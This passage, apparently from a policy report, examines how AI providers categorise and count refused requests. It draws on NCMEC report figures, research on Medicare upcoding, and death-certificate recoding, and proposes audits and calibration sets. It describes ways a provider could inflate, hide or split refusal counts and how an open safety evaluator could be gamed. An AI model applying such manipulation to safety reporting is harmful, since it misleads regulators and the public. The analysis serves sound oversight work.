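The breakdown is a great improvement, but the number of reports that concern AI-generated abuse material still depends on which rows a reader adds. The narrowest count is 7,000. Including attempts with a written prompt raises it to 37,000. NCMEC's annual report also includes the 145,000 reports without a written prompt, about 80% of the total, and describes all 182,000 as cases of "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. Someone who uploads an abuse image to an AI tool has very likely committed a serious crime, but without the prompt it is harder to know whether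 they wanted the tool to make a new image.

The 30,000 attempts are probably the closest thing to an official count of refused requests in any harm category. But the description doesn't separate attempts that companies blocked from those that succeeded, and the count leaves out companies that block requests without reporting them.

Although companies put the AI label on far too many reports, they put it on far too few individual files. The form has allowed companies to mark an image or video as AI-generated since October 2023. Between January 2023 and December 2025, companies marked just over 11,000 files this way, while NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 as AI-generated. NCMEC's staff may also make mistakes, and NCMEC doesn't give any agreement figures for them, but a few borderline images can't explain a fourteenfold difference.

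Two AI companies' totals on this form aren't comparable either. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI filed 126,597 reports with NCMEC and Anthropic filed 15,079. Part of the difference presumably comes from OpenAI's larger audience and its image generator. But OpenAI explained in an earlier child safety report that it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that its total includes supplementary reports. Anthropic breaks down its total by detection method, with 12,614 reports from matching uploads against known abuse images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Neither company's total shows how many requests for such material its models refused.

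## Incentives to choose one category over another: upcoding in medical billing

Amazon's reports to NCMEC were misleading even though the company had nothing to gain from the mistake. A company may also prefer a category because the resulting figure benefits it. Choosing a category for that reason when the case doesn't support it is called upcoding. The term comes from American medical billing, where a single diagnosis code can be worth thousands of dollars and researchers have studied the consequences for decades.

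### How a hospital's code becomes a payment

Medicare is the US public health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. It used to reimburse hospitals for what they spent on each patient. Since 1984 it has paid a fixed amount per admission, which depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG). Dafny and Dranove (2006), in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, give the approximate formula:

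payment = base payment × (1 + teaching adjustment) × (1 + adjustment for treating poor patients) × DRG weight

Everything except the weight is the same for all of a hospital's patients. In 1990 the weights ranged from 0.1186 for false labour to 13.4638 for certain patients with a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe. A hospital with a base payment of $3,000 and no adjustments would have received about $356 for the patient with false labour and $40,400 for the patient with a tracheostomy.

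The hospital assigns the patient to a group, so it can raise its income by choosing a better-paid one. Dafny and Dranove use "upcoding" for everything from careful recording of each complication, through generous readings of the rules, to altering the patient's record. Intentionally misstating a diagnosis is fraud. This report uses the term more narrowly and excludes careful recording, because the patient really has the complication. But someone who sees only the bills can't tell careful recording from upcoding, and much of the argument about upcoding is over how to distinguish them.

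### Pneumonia and a change in prices

Pneumonia and other respiratory infections are often hard to distinguish, but Medicare paid hospitals about $2,000 more for the respiratory infection group. *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?* (Silverman and Skinner, working paper 2001, published 2004) measured how often hospitals used the most expensive code for these patients. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of patients given that code rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed non-profit, 23 points at hospitals that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership.

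Some of this increase may have been legitimate. When Medicare introduced the payment groups, it expected some upcoding because hospitals had kept such poor records, according to The Fiscal Times' *Incentives Spike Fee-for-Service Health Costs* (2012). Better records might explain much of the 10-point rise, but they don't easily explain why the rise was more than twice as large at for-profit hospitals. After 1996, following lawsuits and bad publicity, hospitals used the expensive code much less. This drop probably reflects a change in how hospitals coded lung infections rather than in which infections patients had.

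Silverman and Skinner also found some evidence that non-profit hospitals in markets with many for-profit hospitals upcoded almost as much as the for-profit ones. So a hospital's non-profit mission may not keep it from upcoding if its competitors do.

The best evidence that hospitals respond to the price of a code is *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005). Prices usually change because treatment costs have changed, which makes it hard to tell whether hospitals are responding to the price or the cost. Dafny used a 1988 price change that had a different cause.

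About 40% of the codes came in pairs, with a higher payment for the "top" code. Before 1988, hospitals used the top code for every patient over 69 and for younger patients with complications. A 75-year-old with an irregular heartbeat got the top code whether or not anything else was wrong. Officials then found that older patients weren't significantly more expensive to treat, so they removed the age rule and recalculated the weights. The same 75-year-old now needed a recorded complication to qualify. Payments rose by an average of 11.3% for top codes and fell by 6.2% for bottom codes. According to Dafny and Dranove, this made coding a complication worth about $550 more per admission.

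Dafny examined a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991. Hospitals moved patients into the codes whose prices had risen most, and gained an estimated $330 million to $425 million a year. For-profit hospitals responded most strongly. The change was mostly in how hospitals coded patients. Except for elective diagnoses, there was little evidence that patients in the affected groups received more intensive care, as measured by costs, operations, days in intensive care and length of stay.

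The new codes may still have been accurate. Before 1988, nobody had much financial reason to record a 75-year-old's complications, so hospitals may have left real ones out. NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), a summary of Dafny's working paper, also reports strong evidence that hospitals spent the extra income on patient care across all diagnoses. But anyone who used the codes to track Americans' health would have seen a rise in complications that was partly or wholly a response to prices.

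Dafny and Dranove also studied what happened to hospitals that left this money unclaimed. They calculated each hospital's "room to upcode", or how much its average weight would rise if it moved every patient from a bottom code to the matching top code. From 1989 to 1992, independent hospitals with more room were more likely to join a for-profit hospital system, usually by handing over their management. Room to upcode didn't predict this before 1988 or after 1992. After joining, these hospitals upcoded more than similar hospitals that didn't join. One for-profit chain based managers' bonuses on how many complications its hospitals coded.

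Upcoding seems to continue. *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, 2024) examined hospitals in five states and included patients with other kinds of insurance, which often use similar payment groups.

### One patient in a private plan

More than half of eligible Medicare members now get their coverage from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. Medicare pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, based on a risk score that predicts how much the person's care will cost. The score combines facts such as age and sex with the diagnoses the insurer reported for the previous year.

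MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022 who has diabetes and isn't eligible for Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes:

| What the insurer reports | Adds to the annual payment | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and other demographic facts | $6,726 | $6,726 |
| Diabetes without complications | $1,284 | $8,010 |
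| Vascular disease | $3,620 | $11,630 |

Adding vascular disease to his record raises the payment by 45%. His treatment may not change, since the insurer receives the fixed payment whatever his care costs.

Insurers can find more diagnoses, for example by searching old medical charts or arranging health assessments. Doctors in traditional Medicare are paid mostly for the procedures they perform, so they have little financial reason to list all of a patient's illnesses. The same patient could easily have a longer list of illnesses in a private plan than in traditional Medicare.

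*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) estimates the size of this effect from county-level data. Switching to a private insurer doesn't make people sicker, so if a county's average reported risk rises as more residents switch, the increase probably comes from coding. The paper found that private plan members' risk scores were 6% to 16% higher than they would have been in traditional Medicare.

### How much it costs, and the insurers' reply

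MedPAC projects that Medicare will pay private insurers $615 billion in 2026, which is $76 billion, or 14%, more than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. It would be wrong to attribute all of this to upcoding. About $57 billion comes from favorable selection, meaning that private plans attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict, even before the insurer adds any codes. Coding accounts for $22 billion. (The two add up to $79 billion, but payments would otherwise have been about $3 billion lower than in traditional Medicare.)

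To estimate the effect of coding, MedPAC compares members of private plans with people in traditional Medicare who match them on age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether they live in an institution. It assumes that the matched groups are equally ill on average and attributes any difference in their risk scores to coding. It projects that private plans' scores will be about 10% too high in 2026, or about 4% after an official reduction.

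Insurers dispute these figures. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo from the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, that puts the difference at only 1.5% to 2%. According to an industry statement in Becker's *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* (2026), MedPAC also ignores the program's "superior value". If people in private plans are sicker than others of the same age and sex, MedPAC's method will count some of their illnesses as excess coding.

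The insurers' better argument is that more complete records explain much of the difference. MedPAC accepts that this is one cause, alongside fraud and others, and that the available data often can't separate them. The evidence on individual diseases is similarly ambiguous. MedPAC cites Kronick and colleagues (2025), who found that private insurers reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate chronic kidney disease 56% more often. But Oseran and colleagues (2025), using laboratory data, found that neither condition was more common among private plans' members. So either private insurers report cases that don't exist, or doctors in traditional Medicare leave many real cases unreported.

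Even accurate diagnosis codes can lead to overpayment, because CMS calculates the payment for each diagnosis from traditional Medicare's incomplete records. Suppose 200 people in traditional Medicare have vascular disease and their doctors record it for only 100. The calculation attributes the cost of treating the other 100 to age, sex and other diagnoses, which raises the payments for those. A private insurer with 200 similar members receives the higher payments, and if it records the disease for all 200, it also receives the payment for vascular disease 200 times. Medicare in effect pays the insurer twice for some of the same illness.

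I think the insurers are probably right that some of the extra coding is accurate, but that doesn't make the two sets of codes comparable. A similar problem would arise if one AI provider checked every refusal for signs that it involved a child while another accepted whatever label its filter produced. The first provider would report serious cases more often, and a careless reader might conclude that its users were worse.

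### What audits, flat cuts and new payment rules achieved

The obvious way to counter upcoding is to check codes against medical records. The health department's inspector general audited selected diagnoses at 30 or more private plans and found that the records didn't support 70% of the codes. When a doctor had reported an acute stroke on a single visit but no hospital had reported one, the diagnosis was wrong 96% of the time, usually because the patient's stroke was in the past. These error rates don't apply to codes in general, because the auditors chose diagnoses that looked suspicious.

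According to MedPAC, CMS's audits have so far been limited. But enforcement seems to change behavior. In *Detecting Medicare Abuse*, Becker, Kessler and McClellan (2004) followed a random sample of elderly patients who went to hospital between 1994 and 1998 with at least one of six illnesses prone to abusive billing. Bills fell for certain types of patients and hospitals where states increased anti-fraud efforts, and patients' health outcomes were no worse. This suggests the extra billing hadn't been paying for anything patients needed.

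Medicare's cheaper approach is to assume that everyone upcodes and reduce all payments. For hospitals, it lowered the annual increase in rates. Dafny and Dranove point out that this punished hospitals that coded honestly as much as those that didn't. For private insurers, CMS has cut every plan's risk scores since 2010, and since 2018 the cut has been about 5.9%, the legal minimum. CMS has never cut more than the minimum. MedPAC estimates that it would take a 9.3% cut in 2026 to cancel the average effect of coding.

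Even the right average would be wrong for most insurers. Take two whose members would both score 100 in traditional Medicare. One codes them at 103 and the other at 120:

| | Careful insurer | Aggressive insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score | 100 | 100 |
| Reported score | 103 | 120 |
| After a 5.9% cut | 97 | 113 |
| After a 9.3% cut | 93 | 109 |

The larger cut takes even more from the insurer that was already underpaid, while the other is still overpaid. These numbers are realistic. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the official cut, while coding at eight organizations averaged more than 20% above traditional Medicare. The gap also distorts competition, because insurers that code more can spend the extra money on benefits that attract members. MedPAC commissioner Scott Sarran said the program "creates irresistible incentives to play the game",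 according to Healthcare Dive.

CMS seems to have had more success by changing which codes earn money. A new version of the risk model, phased in from 2024 to 2026, removes some diagnoses that private insurers reported far more often than traditional Medicare did. One was angina, a type of chest pain, which the plans that coded most aggressively had reported 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. Private insurers had also reported diabetes with complications much more often, so CMS now pays the same amount for diabetes with or without complications, and insurers no longer earn more by moving a patient from one category to the other.

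MedPAC estimates that if the new model had applied fully in 2024, private plans' scores would have been about 9% too high instead of 18%. But insurers are no longer paid extra for members who really do have angina, so the model is less sensitive to some real differences in health. The improvement may also shrink as insurers learn the new rules. When CMS introduced an earlier model that removed some codes, the coding gap grew faster than usual between 2014 and 2015.

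### Who rewards which refusal figure

AI providers aren't paid according to how they categorize a refusal, so any incentive to choose one category over another has to come from how other people react to the published figures. This probably makes the incentive weaker than in medical billing, and it makes the direction of any bias much harder to predict.

A hospital earns more from a code with a higher weight, so an auditor knows which mistakes to look for. An AI provider's incentive is less clear. If it reports 50,000 refusals for requests that sexualize minors, a child-safety group might see this as vigilance, while a school choosing a chatbot might wonder why the product attracts so many people who want such material. A regulator might ask how many requests got through, which the figure doesn't show.

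The same company could want different figures at different times. During the Grok scandal, a large number of refusals for non-consensual imagery would have helped the provider defend its moderation. Amazon's large number of reports to NCMEC, however, made it look worse. A company might therefore want high or low counts in its most serious categories, depending on which case it has in mind.

A provider may also want to report few refusals in total, because business customers and ordinary users dislike refusals of harmless requests. Failing that, it may want the refusals it reports to be ones nobody could object to. A company that gets complaints about prudishness would rather report refusing an exploitative picture than a goth aerobics show.

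### Three ways to bend the figures

Suppose a provider refuses 1,000 requests in a month, and a careful, neutral annotator would label them as in the first column below. The other columns show how the figures change if the provider moves 50 refusals of ordinary sexual content into the category for sexualized minors, moves 60 refusals for non-consensual imagery into "other", or counts each refusal involving minors four times because the user asked for four pictures.

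| Category | Neutral count | Ordinary cases made grave | Embarrassing cases in "other" | One event split into four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualized minors | 20 | 70 | 20 | 80 |
| Non-consensual imagery | 100 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Adult sexual content | 500 | 450 | 500 | 500 |
| Hate | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Other | 80 | 80 | 140 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,060 |

The closest equivalent of hospital upcoding is moving ordinary refusals into a serious category, which here more than triples the count for sexualized minors. The provider could do this without falsifying any individual label, by telling annotators to treat anyone who might be under 25 as a minor or by lowering the score at which a classifier applies the label. Either rule could be a sincere precaution, just as a hospital might sincerely interpret billing rules generously. An outsider who saw only the total couldn't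 tell whether the provider's motive was caution or publicity.

Moving embarrassing refusals into "other" would be a kind of downcoding. It makes the provider in the example appear to receive less than half as many requests for non-consensual imagery as it really does. This may be the easiest manipulation to defend, because consent is so often unclear that an annotator can nearly always say the category didn't quite fit. A vague taxonomy makes it easier still, and under Kamimura's draft format there would be hardly any rule against it.

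An audit modelled on Medicare's would miss this. Those audits check whether the records support the codes that an insurer has submitted. If an auditor checked the 40 refusals still labelled as non-consensual imagery, all of them would pass. The missing 60 are in "other", so the auditor would have to sample that category as well.

An AI provider can split one event into several without mislabeling any of them. Each of the 80 entries for sexualized minors correctly describes what the user asked for, and two annotators who checked them would agree on every one. Medical billers do something similar, called unbundling, when they charge separately for parts of a procedure that should be billed together. An AI provider could split refusals by picture, by retry or by filter, much as platforms can count several actions against one post. It could also merge twenty attempts by one user into a single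 refusal to report a smaller number.

A provider could also combine these methods by putting doubtful cases in "other" and splitting the clear ones into several entries. The grave category would then stay large, and every entry in it would be easy to defend.

### Is there evidence that AI providers do this?

There seems to be no direct evidence that AI providers choose refusal categories to improve their figures, but the usual sources couldn't have revealed this practice. Researchers who study refusals generally assign the labels themselves, so they don't learn how the company would have labelled the same requests. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish refusal counts by category, so outsiders can't check the counts for bias, but the companies also currently have little to gain from biasing them.

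The closest evidence comes from other kinds of reporting, and it doesn't establish a motive. Platforms may have practical reasons for attributing removals to their own terms instead of the law, and Amazon's false alarms hurt the company. A suspicious pattern in refusal figures could just as easily come from a cautious filter or a badly designed form.

Dafny's study suggests a better test than looking for suspicious totals. It used a change in a code's value that was unrelated to the patients. For refusals, a similar change might come from a scandal or new law that suddenly makes one category more important, such as the EU's ban on systems that create non-consensual imagery, which starts in December 2026. Suppose a provider's refusals for non-consensual imagery fall from 1,000 in November to 600 in December, while "other" rises from 500 to 900. News of the ban may have deterred some users,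 but they are unlikely to have switched to miscellaneous harms in exactly the same numbers.

This would still only justify a closer look. The provider might have updated its classifier that month, or the new law might have led its lawyers to adopt a narrower definition in good faith. Dafny could check whether patients' treatment had changed along with their codes. The equivalent here would be for outsiders to relabel prompts from both months and see whether the requests had changed.

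Because no payment depends on how a refusal is categorized, there is also one less reason to check the category. Medicare loses money when an insurer exaggerates a patient's illness, so it has auditors, and a company that lies can face a fraud case. Nobody pays more when an AI provider files a refusal under the wrong category. If a regulator tied fines or lighter supervision to the refusal figures, it would have a good reason to audit them, but it would also give providers a clear incentive to miscode, which they have so far lacked.

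## How to design categories that allow comparison

A provider can skew its figures most easily where a label depends on a judgement that outsiders can't check. A better design would ask annotators for fewer such judgements and give outsiders ways to test the rest. Several of the methods below come from fields that have long had to count the same thing across many organisations, such as mortality statistics.

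### Recording facts before choosing a category

An annotator who labels the pin-up poster as non-consensual imagery has decided several things at once: the woman is real, she hasn't agreed, and a drawing of her in swimwear is intimate enough to count. If a second annotator disagrees about just one of these, the labels differ and nobody can tell why. Annotators could instead answer factual questions and let software apply a written rule to the answers. For the poster, the record might look like this:

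| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the user upload a photograph of a person? | Yes |
| Who is it, according to the user? | A friend |
| Is there any sign that the person agreed or objected? | No |
| How old does the person look? | Adult |
| What clothing does the user ask for? | Swimwear |
| Does the user ask for nudity or a sexual act? | No |
| Should the picture look like a photograph? | No |
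| Does the user name an artist? | Yes, a living one |

Suppose one provider's rule for non-consensual imagery requires a real person other than the user, no sign of consent, nudity or a sexual act, and a realistic picture. The poster doesn't qualify under that rule, but it does under another provider's rule, which also counts swimwear and drawings. The two providers' published counts will differ. Anyone who has the recorded answers can still apply either rule to both providers' refusals, which they couldn't do with only the final labels.

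INHOPE, an association of hotlines that take reports of child abuse material, built a classification on this principle because countries define the material differently. INHOPE's *The Global Standard project* describes a scheme that separates the minimum information needed to assess whether an image is illegal from finer labels for content and context. A system can then use the labels to determine whether the image is illegal in a particular country. According to Safe Online's *A universal language for CSAM classification*, an international group of experts began looking in 2022 for the core characteristics of abuse material in laws around the world, and turned these into defined labels. INHOPE launched the result, the Universal Classification Schema, in March 2023.

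The schema is good evidence that organisations with different laws can agree on which facts to record. It is weaker evidence that their staff record those facts the same way, since INHOPE's *Launching Version 3 of the Universal Classification Schema* (2025) gives no figures on how often two analysts choose the same labels. Members of the Tech Coalition, an industry group, have also adopted a competing voluntary classification for images.

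Recording facts takes more work than choosing a label, and each question is another chance for error. If annotators answer each question correctly 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they answer all four questions correctly only 81% of the time. Some questions will also be harder than others. In *ATBench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, three graduate students classified 50 unsafe runs by the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. On average, they matched the test's final labels 85% of the time for source and for harm, but 67% of the time for the way the agent failed. With separate questions, the provider can at least see where annotators disagree and which definition to rewrite.

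The rule still needs an assumption about whether the friend consented, but that assumption is now written down, so a reader can reverse it and redo the count.

### Rules for overlaps and for "other"

The poster also falls under any style-mimicry rule that covers living artists. If annotators record every category that fits, as recommended earlier, the provider needs a fixed ranking of categories only when it publishes single-label totals. All providers should then use the same ranking, because changing it can move many cases to a different category.

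American death statistics show how much a change in classification rules can alter a category's count. A doctor may list several conditions on a death certificate, but the statistics count one underlying cause. In 1999 the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions. If a certificate lists both a stroke and pneumonia, for example, the stroke is now more likely to be counted as the underlying cause. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, classified the same deaths under both revisions and found that the new one attributed 30% fewer to influenza and pneumonia.

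The ICD also has a sensible rule for vague labels. Under its tenth revision, coders ignore an uninformative cause of death, such as cardiac arrest, if the certificate lists something more specific. Under a similar rule for refusals, annotators would use "other" only when no named category fits, and the "undetermined" label suggested earlier when they have too little information.

Providers must also agree on how to classify cases with missing information. The ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases counted "fracture, cause unspecified" as a fall, and the tenth has no similar code. The National Safety Council's *Technical Appendix Introduction* gives this as the probable reason the tenth revision assigns about 16% fewer deaths to falls. A provider that files every unclear picture of a woman under non-consensual imagery would inflate that category in the same way.

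Written rules can settle many borderline cases too. The most developed set for AI is probably in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot safety test from the non-profit MLCommons. It lists twelve hazards, each with examples of acceptable and unacceptable responses. Its guidance would resolve most of the hard hate requests discussed earlier. A poem calling lawyers parasites is acceptable because profession isn't a "sensitive personal characteristic". The segregation-era sign falls under an exception for education, and the fictional bigot under one for narratives. For the birthday banner with the reclaimed slur, the guidance is to assume benign intent if the case is truly ambiguous. Some people will dislike these answers, but annotators who follow the rules should at least produce similar counts.

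AILuminate, however, avoids the problem of overlaps by assigning each prompt to a hazard in advance. Annotators decide only whether the response is unacceptable under any of the twelve hazards. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this can put a violation in the wrong category. A response that endorses violence against a race belongs under both hate and violent crimes, and a prompt about defamation may produce help with a crime instead. Providers labelling real refusals can't use this method, because users' requests don't come with a category.

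### How fine the categories should be

Merging two categories that annotators often confuse removes the confusion from the statistics. In this invented example, two annotators sort 1,000 refusals:

| | B: hate | B: harassment | B: sexual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hate | 130 | 60 | 10 | 200 |
| A: harassment | 60 | 130 | 10 | 200 |
| A: sexual | 10 | 10 | 580 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 600 | 1,000 |

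The annotators agree on 840 refusals, and kappa is 0.71. If the provider merges hate and harassment into "abuse", the annotators agree on 960 and kappa rises to 0.92, although they are no better at labelling. The provider can also no longer tell hate from harassment.

Merging the wrong pair of categories lowers kappa. If the provider combines hate with sexual content, raw agreement rises slightly, from 84% to 86%, but kappa falls to 0.56. The annotators could already tell those two apart, so the merger removes the distinction they made best and keeps the one they found difficult. Raw agreement can never fall when categories merge, so it is a poor guide to which ones to merge.

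Merging categories can remove distinctions that public statistics need. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) groups AILuminate's twelve hazards into seven for a small guard model, combining hazards that had too few training examples or that a model detects in similar ways. Hate is merged with defamation, privacy with intellectual property, and child sexual exploitation with sexual crimes and adult pornography. The paper describes its grouping as "lossy but consistent". The last merger may be reasonable for a filter that blocks all three anyway, but it would make public statistics very hard to interpret, since a count of "sexual content" could refer to any of the three.

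Very fine categories have the opposite problem, because some will be nearly empty. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxonomy with 25 categories at the gaming company Roblox. Policy experts labelled 2,872 test examples, and at least two out of three had to agree on a label. Seven categories had five examples or fewer. Intellectual property had just one, so a system could only score 0% or 100% in that category.

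A nested list is probably the best compromise. Annotators would use fine categories grouped into a few broad ones, and the provider would publish annotator agreement at both levels. Readers could then use the broad figures where the fine labels were unreliable. The broad groups would still have to suit the people who use the statistics, because even perfect agreement would not make up for mixing crimes against children with pornography.

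### One hidden set for every provider

Two providers can share a codebook and still make different mistakes. To measure these, an independent body could assemble a calibration set, a fixed collection of requests that every provider labels with its usual staff or software. The body would keep the reference labels secret and publish an error table for each provider. Take 100 requests whose reference label is hate:

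| | Labelled hate | Labelled harassment | Labelled "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Provider B | 80 | 2 | 18 |

Both providers have a sensitivity of 0.80 for hate, so each misses 20% of hate cases. A's missed cases inflate its harassment total, while most of B's are labelled "other". Readers need the whole table to see this difference and to correct the published totals for labelling errors.

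These estimates are only as precise as the set is large. The standard error of a sensitivity Se measured on n true cases is

√[Se(1 − Se) / n]

For a sensitivity of 0.80 measured on 100 cases, the standard error is √(0.16 / 100) = 0.04, so the true value probably lies between about 0.72 and 0.88. Halving the error takes four times as many cases. The set can still be fairly small, because a member of one category is a non-member of the others. With eleven categories of 100 requests each, and one reference label per request, every category has 1,000 non-members for measuring specificity. A specificity of 0.98 would then have a standard error of about 0.004. Comparisons between providers are usually a little more precise than these errors imply, because all providers label the same items and an unusually hard batch lowers all their scores.

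The calibration set also needs hard cases. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which evaluates how AI agents handle risk, compared the most common verdict of five AI judges with human labels. The verdict matched the human label in 37 of 38 cases where the judges were unanimous, but in only 29 of 46 where they were divided. A calibration set containing only the unanimous cases would have put accuracy at 97%, compared with 79% for the full sample. *AURA-Eval* also excluded four scenarios because the user's request was too ambiguous for a defensible label. A benchmark can leave such requests out, but a calibration set should include some, labeled "undetermined", because real logs will contain many.

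Keeping the calibration set secret is difficult because providers have to see the requests to label them. AILuminate, which faces a similar problem, has 12,000 prompts for official tests and another 12,000 for practice, drawn at random from the same pool, plus a reserve that MLCommons can rotate into the official set. A calibration set would need regular replacements too. The independent body should also mix its items, unmarked, into each provider's ordinary labelling queue. Otherwise a provider could send them to its most careful reviewers and use a less accurate classifier for its real refusals.

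A committee sets the reference labels, and it may be wrong. If it decides that lawyers are a protected group, every provider's errors will be measured against that definition. The figures would still be comparable because the definition is the same for every provider, but people who reject it will reasonably ignore the figures.

### Letting outsiders relabel real refusals

A calibration set measures mistakes only on the requests chosen for it, which may not resemble the ones a provider really gets. Outsiders could instead relabel a random sample of actual refusals, much as researchers in the US-UK Diagnostic Project rediagnosed patients from both countries.

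Suppose a provider reports 100,000 refusals, 10,000 of them for hate. Auditors relabel 200 of the hate refusals and confirm 160, or 80%. They also relabel 600 of the other 90,000 and find 12 that are hate, or 2%. Their estimate of the true total is therefore

0.80 × 10,000 + 0.02 × 90,000 = 8,000 + 1,800 = 9,800

The provider's total was almost right, though a fifth of its hate labels were wrong. The 95% range is about 8,650 to 10,950. Most of the uncertainty comes from refusals outside the hate category, where each of the 12 cases represents 150 others. Auditors could improve the estimate by reviewing more of these refusals, though they would spend most of their time reading material that isn't hate.

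Relabelling refused prompts raises privacy concerns because they include names, photographs and confessions that users didn't expect strangers to read. Ghosh and colleagues wrote their own prompts partly because they considered it almost impossible to use recorded ones. Relabelling requires less disclosure, since the auditors don't need to publish the prompts or send them to anyone. They could work inside the provider's secure system and take away only labels and totals. Hashes in a refusal log would let them confirm that the provider hadn't swapped the prompts.

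Removing names would protect users further, but it can also remove the information that determines the category. If software replaces "Taylor Swift" with a blank, the auditor can't tell whether the request was about a celebrity, a classmate or an invented person. A tag such as "public figure" would preserve some of this information, but the auditor would have to trust whoever assigns it. For photographs there may be no good substitute, because blurring a face also hides the person's apparent age.

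Child abuse material needs separate treatment. In many countries it is a crime for ordinary researchers to hold it, so neither the auditors' sample nor the calibration set can include it. Hotline analysts already classify such images and exchange reports through INHOPE's secure platform, so they could perhaps relabel this material for the auditors. A provider might not need to replace its own labels first, because INHOPE's *Global Standard Project* lists mapping the schema to other organisations' systems among its uses. Relabelling would need funding and would expose more people to the material, which the schema is partly meant to prevent.

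### When a definition changes

Even a good definition will need revision. If a provider starts to count swimwear as intimate in January, its January figure for non-consensual imagery will jump, and readers won't know how much of the jump came from a change in user behavior.

Health statisticians solve this by classifying one year's deaths under both the old and the new rules. The comparability ratio for a cause is

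C = deaths assigned to the cause under the new rules / deaths assigned to it under the old rules

For the move to the tenth revision, Anderson and colleagues used 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, about 80% of that year's total. Septicaemia had 17,791 deaths under the old rules and 21,258 under the new ones, so its ratio is 1.1949. Other causes moved by anything from almost nothing to more than half:

| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason |
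|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Other causes take precedence more often |
| Viral hepatitis | 0.8343 | HIV takes precedence if the certificate lists both |
| Cancer | 1.0068 | Gains and losses nearly cancel out |
| Kidney disease | 1.2320 | Now includes end-stage renal disease |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | Now includes most of what used to be "presenile dementia" |

To compare 1998 with 1999, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) multiplies the 1998 death rate by the ratio. A provider could adjust its refusal counts in the same way. Suppose it reports 1,000 refusals for non-consensual imagery in December and 1,500 in January, after changing the definition. It relabels a sample of December's refusals and finds 100 cases under the old definition and 160 under the new one. The ratio is 1.6, so December's comparable figure is about 1,600. Refusals therefore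 fell by about 6%, although the reported counts rose by 50%.

The ratio shows only the net change, so it can hide large movements between categories. Cancer's ratio is close to 1, yet many deaths moved into the category from pneumonia while others moved out of it to HIV. A provider should therefore publish the full table of old labels against new ones. Ratios also go out of date. The ratio for Alzheimer's disease was 1.55 in the 1996 data, but doctors were reporting more of the dementia that the new rules reclassified, so Anderson and colleagues thought the ratio for 1999 could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9. A ratio for the whole country may also be wrong for one age group, just as a ratio from a provider's English prompts may be wrong for its Tamil ones.

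Even this very large study underrepresented the hardest cases. Coding software rejected more than 450,000 certificates, and staff had coded only 13,703 of them by hand in time for publication. A provider that relabels old refusals with a new classifier should check what happens to those the classifier leaves unlabeled.

Another drawback of double-coding is that it requires AI companies to keep old prompts. A provider that deletes refused requests after 30 days has only that long to label a sample twice, and would have to plan each change of definition or classifier around that limit.

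AILuminate handles new versions differently, by requiring companies to give the version number with their results and declare results from withdrawn versions obsolete. This works for a test because anyone can run the new version on the same system, but nobody can repeat what users did last December.

### Sending every provider the same requests

A simpler alternative is to write one set of requests, send it to every provider and compare the responses. Whoever writes a request chooses its category in advance, so the comparison doesn't depend on the providers' own taxonomies. The refusal rates also have the same denominator. If two systems each receive the same 1,000 hateful prompts and one refuses 900 while the other refuses 500, retries and differences in users can't explain the gap.

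AILuminate is the best-developed test of this kind, although it counts unacceptable responses instead of refusals. Its official set has 1,000 prompts for each of twelve hazards. The test divides a system's share of unacceptable responses by that of a reference system, a composite of the two safest small open models. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", up to 1.5 "Good", up to 3 "Fair" and anything higher "Poor". "Excellent" instead requires that at most 0.1% of responses be unacceptable.

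AILuminate uses several AI models together to judge responses. Ghosh and colleagues consider this evaluator's errors the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They designed it to miss as few violations as possible, so it produces many false alarms. A system's margin of error can span more than one grade. They argue that the same bias affects the reference system, and that this substantially reduces the effect on grades.

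That argument is only partly right, because when violations are rare, shared false alarms make every system look more like the reference than it is. Suppose the evaluator catches 95% of real violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses. A system with a true violation rate of 0.5% would have a measured rate of about 2.5%, and a reference with a true rate of 1% would have a measured rate of about 2.9%. The true ratio of 0.5 would be graded "Very Good", but the measured ratio of about 0.84 would be graded only "Good".

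Outsiders can't check how large these errors are for particular kinds of response, because MLCommons keeps the evaluator's models secret. It has good reason to, since a company could otherwise use the evaluator to filter its system's responses and get a perfect score without the system being perfectly safe.

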